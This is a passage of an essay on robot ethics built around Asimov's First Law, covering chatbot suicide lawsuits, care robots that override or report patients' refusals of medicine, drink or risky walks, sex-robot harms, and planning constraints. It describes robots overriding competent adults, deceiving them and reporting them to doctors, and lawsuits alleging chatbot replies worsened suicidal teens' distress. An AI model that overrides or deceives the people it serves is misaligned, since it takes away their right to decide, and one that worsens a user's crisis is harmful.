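Lawsuits against chatbot companies have raised the question of whether a company should intervene after a warning sign. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said that no message had directed him to a crisis line when he mentioned suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict on that question.

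Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody ended the conversations or started an emergency procedure. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are accurate, a system can repeatedly make the referrals that the American laws require while the danger continues. Both families also alleged that the chatbot's own replies made things worse, which would mean it did harm as well as allowing it.

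### Privacy and false alarms

Requiring a robot to alert someone whenever its owner might be suicidal would mean monitoring what he says in his own home. Under a rule like the Chinese draft, a stranger would sometimes join a conversation he thought was private. Pirni and colleagues include a robot that tells health workers about a patient's wish to end his life among their examples of machines that might violate a person's private sphere for his own good. If the owner expects the robot to report him, he may stop confiding in it, and the robot would then lack the information it needs to help him.

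False alarms would be common even with a good detector. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the same share of 100,000 robot owners did so each week, and a detector flagged 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would correctly flag 135 people each week and wrongly flag nearly 1,000, so only about one alert in eight would be correct.

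The harm a false alarm does depends on how the robot responds. Mistakenly sending the police to 1,000 homes every week would frighten many people and could put some in danger, while asking 1,000 people whether they are thinking of suicide would cause some embarrassment. In a 2014 review, Dazzi and colleagues found no evidence that asking makes people more likely to have suicidal thoughts. A robot can therefore ask on weak evidence and require stronger evidence before it takes measures such as calling the police.

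If he says yes, it could offer to call a crisis line and stay with him while he talks. It could also contact a relative or friend he chose when setting up the robot, on terms he agreed to then. Calling an ambulance without asking makes sense if he has already hurt himself or appears to be about to. The owner should know all this, including who will see a record of what he says, before he first confides in the robot.

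## May a care robot override a refusal to keep someone safe?

Most of the refusals a care robot meets don't involve a wish to die. A woman may not want her heart tablet, a man may ask for whisky against his doctor's advice, or a widow of 80 may set off alone up a steep path. In these examples, all three are competent adults who know the risks.

Read literally, the First Law requires the robot to interfere with each of them, since the inaction clause outranks their orders. The usual limits on responsibility for omissions don't apply, because the robot knows about the danger, can easily act, and has the job of looking after these people. It would have to make the woman take her tablet, pour the whisky down the sink and keep the door locked. If it could only give her the tablet by holding her down and bruising her, its duty not to injure her would conflict with its duty not to let her come to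 harm.

### The freedom to take risks

The steep walk discussed earlier is Tom Sorell's example, from *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* (Robohub, 2017). Sorell accepts that Asimov's laws would suit a robot meant mainly to keep an old person safe. But people often use such technology to help old people live by their own choices for longer, and a robot that locks them in defeats that purpose.

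Sorell thinks a competent adult is entitled to judge for herself whether the walk is worth the risk. His objection therefore still applies to a robot that counts her enjoyment of the walk as a benefit, because that robot could stop her whenever its estimate of the risk was high enough. In Feinberg's terms, a robot that stops her wrongs her, even if its prediction that she would fall was correct.

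Sorell thinks that if she risks only minor injury, the robot should neither prevent her from going nor tell others about it. Even a robot that opened the door would break this rule if it then texted her daughter.

The limit to minor injury is stricter than the rule in medicine, where competent adults may refuse treatment even if they will die without it. In *Re C* (1994), a man with paranoid schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. His surgeon gave him a 15% chance of surviving without the operation. The English court found that he understood what the doctors had told him, so it upheld his refusal, and he survived. Confining someone to her house is also a serious interference, even if the right to refuse surgery is partly a right not to be cut, and she may mind confinement more than an injection.

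Overriding people doesn't always protect them. Tinetti and colleagues (1992) followed 397 nursing home residents and found that 17% of those physically restrained by staff had a serious injury from a fall, compared with 5% of the others. Staff may have restrained the residents who were most likely to get hurt, so the restraints may not explain the whole difference. Still, the figures don't support the assumption that restraint prevents injuries.

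### Doubtful capacity and grave danger

Even strong defenders of liberty allow some interference. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too distracted to think.

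Feinberg developed this into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism allows interference with a choice that isn't really voluntary, or a brief interruption to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrides an informed and voluntary choice for the person's own good. If a care robot blocks the widow's path for a few seconds to tell her about a landslide, that is soft paternalism. It becomes hard paternalism if the robot still won't move after she has heard the warning.

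Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that riskier choices require more decision-making capacity. On their view, someone could be competent to accept a safe, life-saving drug but not to refuse it. Critics find this odd because both choices require understanding the same facts. A better approach is to keep one standard of capacity but look for stronger evidence that the person meets it when more is at stake. A robot could accept someone's refusal of a vitamin pill without comment but ask her several questions if she refuses insulin. If her answers show that she understands, the danger gives the robot no further reason to override her.

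Some people can't safely decide for themselves. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) discusses a robot that stops its user from leaving a building. Letting the robot decide may support the autonomy of someone who can't keep himself safe, but it also takes a free choice away from him. English law lets carers restrain a person who lacks capacity only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to him, and only in proportion to how likely and serious the harm is. A robot could follow that rule by keeping the street door shut on a freezing night but leaving the door to a walled garden open in the afternoon.

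### How the Andersons scored a refusal

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson tried to use a computer to find such a balance. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers whether to accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

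The program weighs three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect autonomy. Each can be outweighed by another. For each duty, both options, trying again and accepting the refusal, get a score from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction). Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the worker thinks the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and isn't refusing because of outside pressure, pain, medication or irrational fears. Forcing treatment on a patient isn't one of the program's options, so it has no score.

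Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man refuses an antibiotic for a deadly infection because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
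| A man refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he wrongly believes he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| A patient whose depression stems from a large facial growth refuses simple surgery to remove it | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program subtracts the scores of one option from those of the other. It then uses a technique called inductive logic programming to find conditions that fit all four correct answers and none of the wrong ones. It found four sets of conditions, labelled A to D here. One option is better than the other if its lead on every duty reaches the minimum in at least one row:

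| Set | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| B | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| D | −4 | 3 | −2 |

A minimum of −4 has no effect, since no difference can be lower. In words, the health worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

For the man who wrongly believes he has no cancer, trying again scores 2 points better than the alternative on both harm and benefit (1 − (−1) = 2), but 2 points worse on autonomy (−1 − 1 = −2). These differences meet the conditions in set C, so the worker should try again.

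Now suppose he knows he is dying and has had enough of hospitals. Accepting his refusal then scores +2 for autonomy, and trying again scores 3 points lower, which is too low to satisfy B, C or D. Accepting satisfies A because its autonomy score is 3 points higher, whatever the scores for harm and benefit, so the answer would be the same even if he were going to die the next day. A single point on the autonomy scale decides the case, and the program relies on the health worker to supply that score.

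This rule contradicts the inaction clause, under which no refusal could outweigh a death. MedEthEx needed only four of the 18 possible cases to learn a rule that gave the correct answers in the other 14. But those answers came from Buchanan and Brock's book and the team's own ethicist, so the program's success shows only that it reproduced their judgement. The Andersons accept that the method works only where ethicists agree. They argue in their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good* that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree.

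### When the robot notifies someone

The Andersons then programmed the rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot that can bring a patient her medicine, remind her to take it and email an overseer, usually a doctor. The doctor enters the time of the dose, the worst harm that missing it could do and how soon, and the greatest benefit of taking it and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot uses these figures to calculate how the scores change over time. It reminds the patient when doing so becomes better than keeping quiet, and emails the doctor only if the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

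Suppose that missing a heart drug could do the maximum harm, 2, after eight hours, and that the harm grows at a steady rate. Reporting her scores −1 for autonomy, and keeping quiet scores +1. After two hours, reporting scores 0.5 for preventing harm and keeping quiet scores −0.5. This difference of 1 satisfies set C, so the robot sends the email. With a painkiller that does no harm if she misses it and has a maximum benefit of 1, the difference in benefit never exceeds 2. Set D requires 3, so the robot never reports her. AZoRobotics similarly describes the robot backing off when the drug is a painkiller, but insisting or reporting the refusal when the patient can't survive without the drug.

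This calculation treats her refusal as less than fully autonomous. If keeping quiet scored +2 for autonomy, reporting would score 3 points lower, and the robot could never report her, however much danger she was in. Yet Scientific American describes the patient as competent and omits the autonomy condition from the rule. Under that version, the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare.

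The figures the doctor enters don't cover the patient's reasons for refusing, so the robot would report two women at the same hour even if one had carefully weighed the side effects of her heart drug and the other had misread the label. MedEthEx would have advised a health worker to accept the first woman's refusal. The flaw is serious, though an email does much less damage than force would, and the doctor can ask her why she refused. The robot could also ask her and include her answer in the message.

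In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) extended the method to seven duties and six actions, which include warning the patient and notifying someone else. In their example, warning the patient scores −1 for autonomy and notifying someone else scores −2, so notification counts as the greater intrusion. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the approach to a simulated robot and a physical one.

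### What people accept

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, studied what people think of a robot that uses force. They first interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Each heard a story about a robot nurse that forcibly medicates a patient. Most reacted with fear or dislike, and many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When the interviewer asked about a human nurse, some thought this would be worse, because a person would know what she was doing. Others preferred a human because the patient could at least ask her why. About two thirds held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible.

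Four experiments followed, with 2,150 participants in total. In the story, set in 2035, a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to make sure a patient takes a drug, and the nurse either forces the patient to take it or respects the patient's refusal. Participants rated the decision on a seven-point scale. They generally preferred nurses who respected the refusal. They rated the robot as favourably as the human for respecting the refusal, but 0.56 to 1.44 points lower than the human for using force.

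Laakasuo and colleagues varied the story to find out what caused the gap. It remained when they described the robot as highly competent, when the patient died the next day of an unrelated illness, and when the supervising doctor was also an AI. Competence did matter for human nurses. Participants thought better of an incompetent human nurse who followed the doctor's order than of one who disobeyed it, perhaps because they didn't trust the nurse's judgment.

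These results provide little evidence about patients in serious danger. The doctor's order implied some danger, but the nurse in the story had reason to think the drug wasn't absolutely necessary. One resident, an 83-year-old woman, objected to force for that reason.

In a 2023 experiment, 524 adults, most of them from Brazil or Portugal, read about a nurse whose patient refused a drug. The nurse explained why the drug mattered, then either respected the refusal or told the patient she would have to take it. Participants rated respecting the refusal 5.16 out of 7 for moral acceptability and insisting 4.54, with no difference found between human and robot nurses. They found the insistent nurse much less warm (3.39 against 4.88), but slightly more competent and more trustworthy. People may object more to a robot gripping someone than to a robot insisting, although the two studies differed in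 other ways too.

The severity of the illness seems to matter as well. A Robohub survey described a patient, Annie, who refuses her medicine, and asked which responses by a robot would be permissible given various consequences for her health. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Vanderelst and Willems in which people generally rejected care robots violating a patient's autonomy. The strength of their objection depended on whether the robot repeated its request or used force, and on whether the patient had acute schizophrenia or slightly impaired vision.

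The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, received 325 responses to a poll about cases similar to the whisky one. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself, and Jack, a severely obese man of 42 who has had a stroke and wants junk food. Their doctors have advised against the alcohol and the junk food. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should comply at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents were evenly split.

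Ownership is a poor basis for deciding how much control patients have over their own lives. A rich woman who owned her robot could drink what she liked, while a poorer neighbour who had borrowed the same model from a hospital would have to follow the doctor's advice. An owner may fairly forbid some uses of a machine, but lending someone a wheelchair doesn't entitle a hospital to decide where she goes in it.

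Vignettes and polls cannot settle what a robot may do, because most people could be wrong about it. They also measure reactions to a few sentences about an imaginary patient, and someone who approves of an insistent robot after reading about one might feel differently after hearing it every morning for a year. In the 2023 experiment, only 11.5% of participants said they had ever needed home care themselves, and the Robohub poll's respondents were self-selected.

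### Between obeying and forcing

A robot has several options short of force, and they suit some refusals better than others:

| Response | Refused heart tablet | Request for whisky | Steep walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind | Say that the dose is due | Mention the doctor's advice | Mention the ice on the path |
| Persuade | Ask why, and explain the risk | Suggest a smaller glass | Suggest an easier route |
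| Delay | Offer it again in an hour | Ask him to wait until dinner | Ask her to wait until the rain stops |
| Refuse to help | Does not apply | Leave him to fetch the bottle | Decline to carry her bag |
| Call a person | Ask a nurse to talk to her | Ask his doctor for advice | Tell a neighbour when to expect her |

Reminding someone interferes least with their choices, and it is enough if they have forgotten. But once the woman has said no, another reminder becomes pressure, because she hasn't forgotten. The care home residents who were asked about refused therapy didn't want that pressure from a robot.

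The robot can respect her judgement while trying to persuade her if it gives her true and relevant information. It might learn that the tablets make her dizzy, which a doctor could fix. It shouldn't claim that it will be sad if she refuses, because that exploits her attachment to it and has nothing to do with her heart.

Delay is most useful when a choice may be impulsive, as long as the robot is open about the delay. A robot that pretends it can't find the whisky is deceiving its owner. One respondent to the Robohub poll suggested that the robot should refuse once or twice and then obey. That would give Emma time to reconsider, but she would soon learn to repeat the request until the robot obeyed.

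Emma can't walk to the cupboard, so if the robot refuses to bring her a drink, it effectively bans her from drinking. Refusing would be a neutral compromise with someone who could fetch the drink himself, since the robot would neither supply it nor prevent it. Refusing Emma could also be dangerous, because a heavy drinker who stops suddenly can have seizures. The robot should agree with her and her doctor beforehand on how much it will bring, and it could reasonably refuse to bring more.

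Calling a person is already possible. According to Berlinger et al. (2026), ElliQ can keep track of a user's medicines and notify a caregiver if she isn't feeling well. It is also the hardest option to judge. Sorell regards telling others about a minor risk as a failure of respect, and the Andersons' later scores also count heavily against it. But a doctor who doesn't know that a patient has stopped taking a drug may prescribe a higher dose. The best time to resolve this is when the user first gets the robot. She can decide then whom it may tell and about which medicines, and it should let her know before it sends anything.

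If a care robot has good reason to doubt that a patient understands her refusal of a dose of medicine, it may call a nurse without her agreement. The nurse can then find out whether she understands the risk. If she does, the nurse should leave the decision to her, and the robot should stop asking about that dose.

A robot in someone's home is hardly ever justified in using force. It may catch the arm of a woman who is about to step in front of a bus she hasn't seen, just as Mill's passer-by may pull back a man who doesn't know that the bridge ahead is unsafe. Medicine rarely has to be taken within seconds, so if she refuses it, there is usually time to fetch a person who can assess her capacity and decide what to do. Hiding the tablet in her porridge would avoid a struggle, but it would override her refusal just as completely, and she may stop trusting her food as well as the robot.

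## Can a companion or sex robot harm people who do not use it?

A robot that always respects its owner's wishes may still harm someone else. The First Law protects "a human being", whether or not that person owns the robot, so it plainly covers a visitor the robot knocks over. The owner's partner is a less obvious case. Dolan (2020), in *Men incorrectly believe their female partners would be okay...*, reports that men tend to like the idea of sex robots more than women do, and wrongly assume that their partners agree. Critics of sex robots argue that machines built to look like women and agree to everything harm even women who never meet one.

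### Women as the "human being"

A legal scholar made this argument from the First Law in 2020. She reads "human being" to mean women as a group, since nearly all sex robots have female bodies and the law already gives special protection to minorities and other vulnerable groups. She reads "harm" to include damage to dignity through objectification (treating someone's body as a thing to be manipulated) and commodification (treating a person as something to buy and sell).

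She applies both halves of the law. A sex robot actively injures women because it is programmed to be always available and to do anything. It harms them passively through the way companies make it, because buyers assemble an ideal body and personality without thinking of women as people with their own wishes.

The passive half of the complaint doesn't fit Asimov's wording. His inaction clause covers harm that a robot could prevent, and no robot can prevent the manufacture of its own body, so this part of the complaint applies to the maker and the buyer instead.

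The scholar then weighs the rights involved under European law. The user has a claim to sexual freedom, based on the rights to private life and health, and the company has the freedom to do business. She thinks women's dignity and equality can limit both. She cites the *Omega* case, in which the European Court of Justice let Germany ban a company from offering games that simulated killing people. Germany based the ban on human dignity, so it didn't have to show that players became violent. She still opposes a ban on sex robots because the evidence is too limited and some people might benefit from them.

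She concedes that any harm to women depends on how men come to see and treat them, but she calls the trade in sex robots a necessary condition of this indirect harm. Objectification is much older than sex robots, so the trade is necessary only for whatever harm the robots add. The argument therefore needs some estimate of how much better off women would be if nobody sold sex robots.

### From design to attitudes to injury

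In *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, Danaher (2017) finds that most objections of this kind share a structure. The premise is that sex robots represent bad sexual norms, and the conclusion is that making or using the robots will have bad consequences.

Kathleen Richardson, who launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015, argues that designers model sex robots on prostitution, where only the client's wishes count. She expects users to extend this attitude to women in general. Sinziana Gutiu argues that a robot that never needs to be asked for consent removes communication and compromise from sex, and lets users act out rape fantasies. Users may then expect the same compliance from women, and some may commit assault. Gutiu favours regulating the robots' design over banning them.

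Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, argues that robots that let men enjoy simulated rape would probably make some men more likely to commit rape. He supports this with a comparison to advertising. Companies spend billions on associating their products with pleasure because it makes people buy them, and these robots would associate rape with pleasure in the same way.

The comparison is plausible but weaker than it seems. Advertisements usually promote things people may freely buy, whereas most men have strong reasons not to commit rape, including concern for the victim and fear of prison. Sparrow himself points out that the same reasoning would apply to shooting humanoid robots for fun, and that researchers have argued for decades about whether violent games and pornography make people violent. Some people expect robots to reduce violence instead, by giving dangerous desires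 a harmless outlet.

Danaher reviews the research on pornography and finds that it doesn't clearly support either side. Many studies find a weak link between pornography and sexual aggression or hostile attitudes, while others find no such link or suggest that aggressive men watch more of it. A robot might have a stronger effect because the user touches it, but nobody knows whether that effect would make him more or less dangerous.

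### What a robot expresses

Sparrow also argues that simulating the rape of a woman expresses contempt for women, even if it never leads to a real assault. The user can't avoid this by insisting that he desires the robot as a robot, because the meaning of an act depends on how the community understands it. Designing such a robot expresses the contempt more strongly than using it, because design takes a team of engineers, funding and long, deliberate work.

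Danaher agrees that many sex robots represent women badly, but does not think this settles the matter. Following the philosopher Andrew Sneddon, he says that a symbol needs an object, someone who interprets it, and some ground for the interpretation, such as resemblance. A designer can change the object by giving the robot a different body or manner, and a society can change its interpretation. Among the Merina of Madagascar, Danaher notes, a husband pays his wife after sex as a sign of respect. The Fore of Papua New Guinea honoured their dead by eating them until the practice spread a fatal brain disease, which gave them a strong reason to find another way of showing respect. Danaher concludes that the consequences should decide whether we change the robots, their meaning or neither.

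Sneddon also distinguishes harms, which happen to individuals, from symbols, which matter because of what they express about relations between people. If he is right, a degrading robot isn't harmful just because it is degrading. In Feinberg's terms, it might wrong women by insulting them without setting back their interests. The First Law would then apply only if the insult had effects, such as humiliating women who learned of it or making them feel less welcome among men who own such robots. Legislators can restrict an insult for other reasons, as Germany did with the killing games, but they should not present the insult as evidence of injury.

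### Why a robot's "yes" matters

Consent can change what a robot may do to a person, but it has no comparable effect on what the person may do to the robot. Eskens (2017), in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, argues that we need consent only from beings that matter morally for their own sake. Present robots feel nothing and have no interests, so ignoring a robot's refusal doesn't wrong it. A programmed "yes" has no moral force either, because the robot doesn't understand what it is agreeing to.

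A robot's simulated consent can affect people because it may teach users what to expect from a human partner. Some American states' rules on sexual conduct require a clear positive sign of consent. Gutiu fears that a robot that never gives such a sign would teach users the older idea that a partner consents unless they say "no".

Danaher suggests programming robots to refuse at random and to give an unmistakable sign whenever they are willing. Sparrow replies that some users will then carry on after a refusal, as any designer could predict. But he also thinks a robot that can't refuse is disrespectful, because it represents a woman who never says no. New Statesman (2017) criticized a setting called "Frigid Farrah" as designed to eroticise a woman's lack of consent.

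Making the robot switch itself off after refusing does not easily resolve the dilemma, because its body still resembles an unconscious person. Danaher opens with an example from the television series *Humans*, in which teenage boys at a party switch off a robot that looks like a woman and plan to take it upstairs, until a girl asks whether they would do the same to a woman they had knocked out.

Sparrow's own solution is to make sex robots look so much like machines that sex with them represents only sex with a machine. This seems the best design for someone who just wants sexual pleasure, but it would disappoint anyone who wants a humanlike companion.

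### Freedom and benefits

Defenders of sex robots argue that adults may do as they like in private if they hurt nobody. They say the robot can't suffer and a user can tell violent fiction from reality. On this view, anyone who wants to restrict the user's conduct must first show that it endangers someone else.

Robots might also help people who have difficulty finding a partner because of a disability, isolation or their work. Germany and the Netherlands already have programmes that support the sexual well-being of disabled people, and robots could add to that support. David Levy, an early advocate, also hoped that robots would replace some human sex workers and so reduce trafficking and abuse. The legal scholar replies that advanced sex toys could provide many of the benefits without representing a woman. Toys can provide sexual pleasure, but they offer little to someone who is lonely.

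These benefits are as uncertain as the harms. For their June 2018 editorial, *I, Sex Robot*, Cox-George and Bewley searched for research on the health effects of sex robots. They found plenty of argument but no primary data on users. According to NZ Herald, they found no evidence that the robots would reduce sex crimes. MedicalBrief reports that they also warned doctors not to take the lack of evidence as reassurance.

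Reason (2018) objected that there was nothing to study, because sex robots barely existed and the editorial's definition required neither artificial intelligence nor robotics. The objection is partly fair, since *I, Sex Robot* counted only four companies selling adult models, at $5,000 to $15,000 each. But if there were no users to study, companies also had no evidence for their health claims.

### What studies of doll owners found

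Researchers have since turned to owners of sex dolls, who are easier to find, but even this research is recent. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a 2020 review, found 29 publications on dolls, of which only five were empirical studies of use and its effects. *Sex Doll Ownership*, another 2020 review, found almost no research on how dolls affect their owners' attitudes and behaviour.

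*Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals who own sex dolls* (Harper, Lievesley and Wanless, 2022) compared 158 men who owned adult-looking dolls with 135 men who owned none. The men answered questions about their beliefs and read descriptions of rape, sexual assault and harassment. For each description, they rated how aroused they would be, how much they would enjoy the situation and how likely they would be to act the same way. The average of these ratings served as a measure of their inclination to sexual aggression.

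| Average score | Doll owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to sexual aggression (1–7) | 1.74 | 1.82 |
| Seeing women as sex objects (1–5) | 2.12 | 1.89 |
| Sexual entitlement (1–5) | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Seeing women as unknowable (1–5) | 2.88 | 2.63 |

Chance could easily explain the small difference in aggression. It is less likely to explain the three differences in belief, though the questions on entitlement didn't measure it very consistently. Both critics and defenders can therefore find support in the study.

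Harper and colleagues report that owners were less inclined to aggression, but this result appeared only after they adjusted for 19 other measures, when higher aggression scores went with lower odds of owning a doll (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.87). The adjusted result is hard to interpret because those measures include the beliefs in the table. If owning a doll made a man see women as objects, and this made him more aggressive, adjusting for the belief would hide part of that effect. The owners also came from online forums and knew that the survey would test what society believes about them, so they had a reason to give reassuring answers.

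Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss surveyed 217 doll owners and compared the 104 who treated the doll as a sex toy with the 113 who treated it as a partner. The partner group attributed more human qualities to their dolls and were moderately more hostile to women. More of them also said that owning a doll had changed their attitudes to women. This fits Sparrow's preference for machines that look like machines, but the survey can't show that humanlike dolls make men hostile, because men who already distrust women may be more likely to want a doll as a partner. In PsyPost's *Researchers astonished by the number of individuals...*, Desbuleux calls for studies that follow owners over time.

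Hostility to women may sometimes come before the use of a sex robot. The Blaze's *Researchers discover men are more likely than women to have sex with robots* describes a Canadian study in which men who were hostile to women expressed more interest in sex with robots. But being interested in a robot is different from owning one, and hostility could both lead to a purchase and grow after it.

The evidence is very thin. These surveys rely on self-reports, the studies of owners concern dolls that can't talk or move, and none measured what happened to any woman. They also can't rule out a small effect that would matter if many men owned robots. Suppose, for illustration, that one man in 1,000 commits a sexual assault in a given year, and that owning a robot raises this to 1.2 in 1,000. Among 158 owners, researchers would expect fewer than one assault a year either way and couldn't detect the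 change. Among 100,000 owners, it would mean 20 more assaults a year.

### One robot and many

A robot that applied the First Law to its own conduct would have trouble with such a harm. In this example, its presence raises the chance that its owner will assault someone in a given year by one in 5,000. If the robot ignores risks that small, so will the other 99,999 robots, and the 20 assaults will still happen. If it must accept no risk, it has to refuse every owner, including the great majority who would never hurt anyone.

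The problem is worse when no single robot makes a noticeable difference, as with a gradual change in how a society regards women. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims too slightly for anyone to feel. Together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone makes nobody noticeably worse off. A robot could follow that principle only if it had information about what the other robots were doing and what they caused together.

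In Asimov's *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots adopt a "Zeroth Law", which ranks above the First Law and forbids them to harm humanity as a whole. One of them, Giskard, acts on it without being sure that humanity will benefit, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. Women are a smaller group than humanity, but a sex robot is no better placed than Giskard was to judge how its behaviour affects the whole group.

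The maker is in a better position because its decision about how a model responds applies to every copy, and because it can compare the effects of different designs. Gutiu suggests letting people sue manufacturers, for example if a marriage ends after one partner starts using a sex robot. This might help a wife who can identify the robot and her loss, but it would do little for a woman who finds men in general slightly less respectful than before, because she couldn't trace the change to any product.

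Danaher proposes treating the introduction of sex robots as a social experiment, using conditions drawn up by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Companies would introduce the robots gradually, monitor their effects, stop if serious harm appeared and compensate people for it. Monitoring would be intrusive because it means collecting data on people's sex lives. The surveys of doll owners suggest it would also have to include people who never bought a robot.

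Van de Poel's conditions also require that subjects can withdraw from an experiment. A user can return his robot, but Danaher admits it is unclear how others affected by the robots could withdraw. A woman can't opt out of living among people who own the robots. Another condition, approval by a democratic body, would at least give her a vote, though Danaher worries that a majority could impose the experiment on the people it affects most.

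## Can a robot be given the rule in a form it can apply?

Makers that have decided which harms their robot should avoid still have to express that decision in a form the robot can apply. Programmers once had to translate the First Law into logic. Makers can now write the rule in English and give it to an AI model, but they then have to find out how the model interprets the words.

### Harm as a constraint on planning

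Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, made an early translation of the rule for planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. They considered assigning a utility to every outcome so that the planner could weigh harms against benefits, but it might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Constraints take less computation because the planner can check them one action at a time.

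They called the stronger of their two constraints dont-disturb. It names a condition C that the agent may not spoil. If W₀ is the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and W₁ to Wₙ are the states after each of its actions, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if:

C is true in W₀ ⇒ C is true in every one of W₁, …, Wₙ

Like the First Law, dont-disturb outranks orders. The weaker constraint, restore, requires only that C be true again at the end, and the order takes priority if the two conflict. Under restore, a robot that moves a woman's walking frame to mop the floor should put it back afterwards.

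In one example, a user tells a planning program to free some disk space, and a constraint protects files that have no backup. Before the program plans a deletion, it checks whether the deletion would break the constraint. If it would, the program looks for a way to make the deletion harmless, such as backing up the file first. If it finds none, it has to free the space some other way or refuse the order.

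Consent would fit easily into this scheme, though Weld and Etzioni did not discuss it. A designer could forbid the robot to break a person's skin unless she has consented, just as the program may not delete a file unless it has a backup. But the planner deals with a missing backup by making one, so it would deal with missing consent by trying to get her to agree, and pressure to agree can make consent invalid. The designer would have to let the robot ask for consent but stop it from planning how to get a particular answer.

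The scheme also fails in the kitchen, where a woman has slipped and the robot can catch her only by bruising her arm. If the constraints protect her from bruises and broken bones, the planner rejects the catch because the robot's action would cause the bruise, but it allows the robot to stand still, which breaks no constraint. The planner can't predict the broken hip either, because Weld and Etzioni assumed that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. They also assumed that the agent has complete information and can predict the result of every action exactly. These assumptions are tolerable when the agent is managing files on a disk, but they don't hold in any home.

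Another weakness is that dont-disturb protects only conditions that were true at the start. If a woman's arm is already bruised, the condition "unbruised" is false from the start, so the constraint would not stop the robot from bruising the same arm again. Accounts of harm that compare people with how they were before have similar trouble with those who are already badly off. A designer could use finer conditions, such as one for each patch of skin, but would have to think of them all in advance.

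Weld and Etzioni knew that their constraints covered only the ban on injuring. They suggested extending the constraints to other people's actions, so that the agent would try to stop a particular person, or everyone, from breaking them, but they saw problems with this. The agent doesn't know what people are trying to do, so it might tidy away someone's things while she is still using them. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. It might also neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. Winfield's robots later did act to prevent harm to others, but only because the researchers had given them the hole's location.

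### Rules in ordinary English

As late as 2009, roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws because nobody knew how to turn rules written in English into a program. Language models have removed that obstacle. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language given to the AI model that directs a robot. The model reads the list before each request and checks whether a proposed action would break any of the rules.

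In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a Google DeepMind study, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had a model write the rules as well. They started with video frames of ordinary homes and offices. Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a dangerous change to each frame, such as adding a chainsaw to a dining table, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then generated several jobs for a robot in the scene, with good and bad instructions for each job, and wrote rules to stop the robot from following the bad ones. For example, a demolition robot may cut wood with the chainsaw, but a robot butler shouldn't swing it around. One resulting rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

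A program builds a constitution from thousands of such rules. It goes through them one by one and adds only those that the constitution doesn't already cover and that create no ethical conflict. Some odd rules remain, such as one against touching door handles without adult supervision, though Sermanet and colleagues point out that a healthcare establishment might want this rule. They don't recommend any single constitution, and they want people to review and edit each one for the place where the robot will work.

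The model can also amend a rule. It generates a case in which following the rule gives a bad result, writes an exception for that case, and repeats this until it can find no more such cases. When Sermanet and colleagues applied this to the First Law, the problem case was surgery, because a robot that may never injure a human can't cut into a patient, even to save his life. The amendment replaces the absolute ban with a duty to minimise harm, so the robot may operate.

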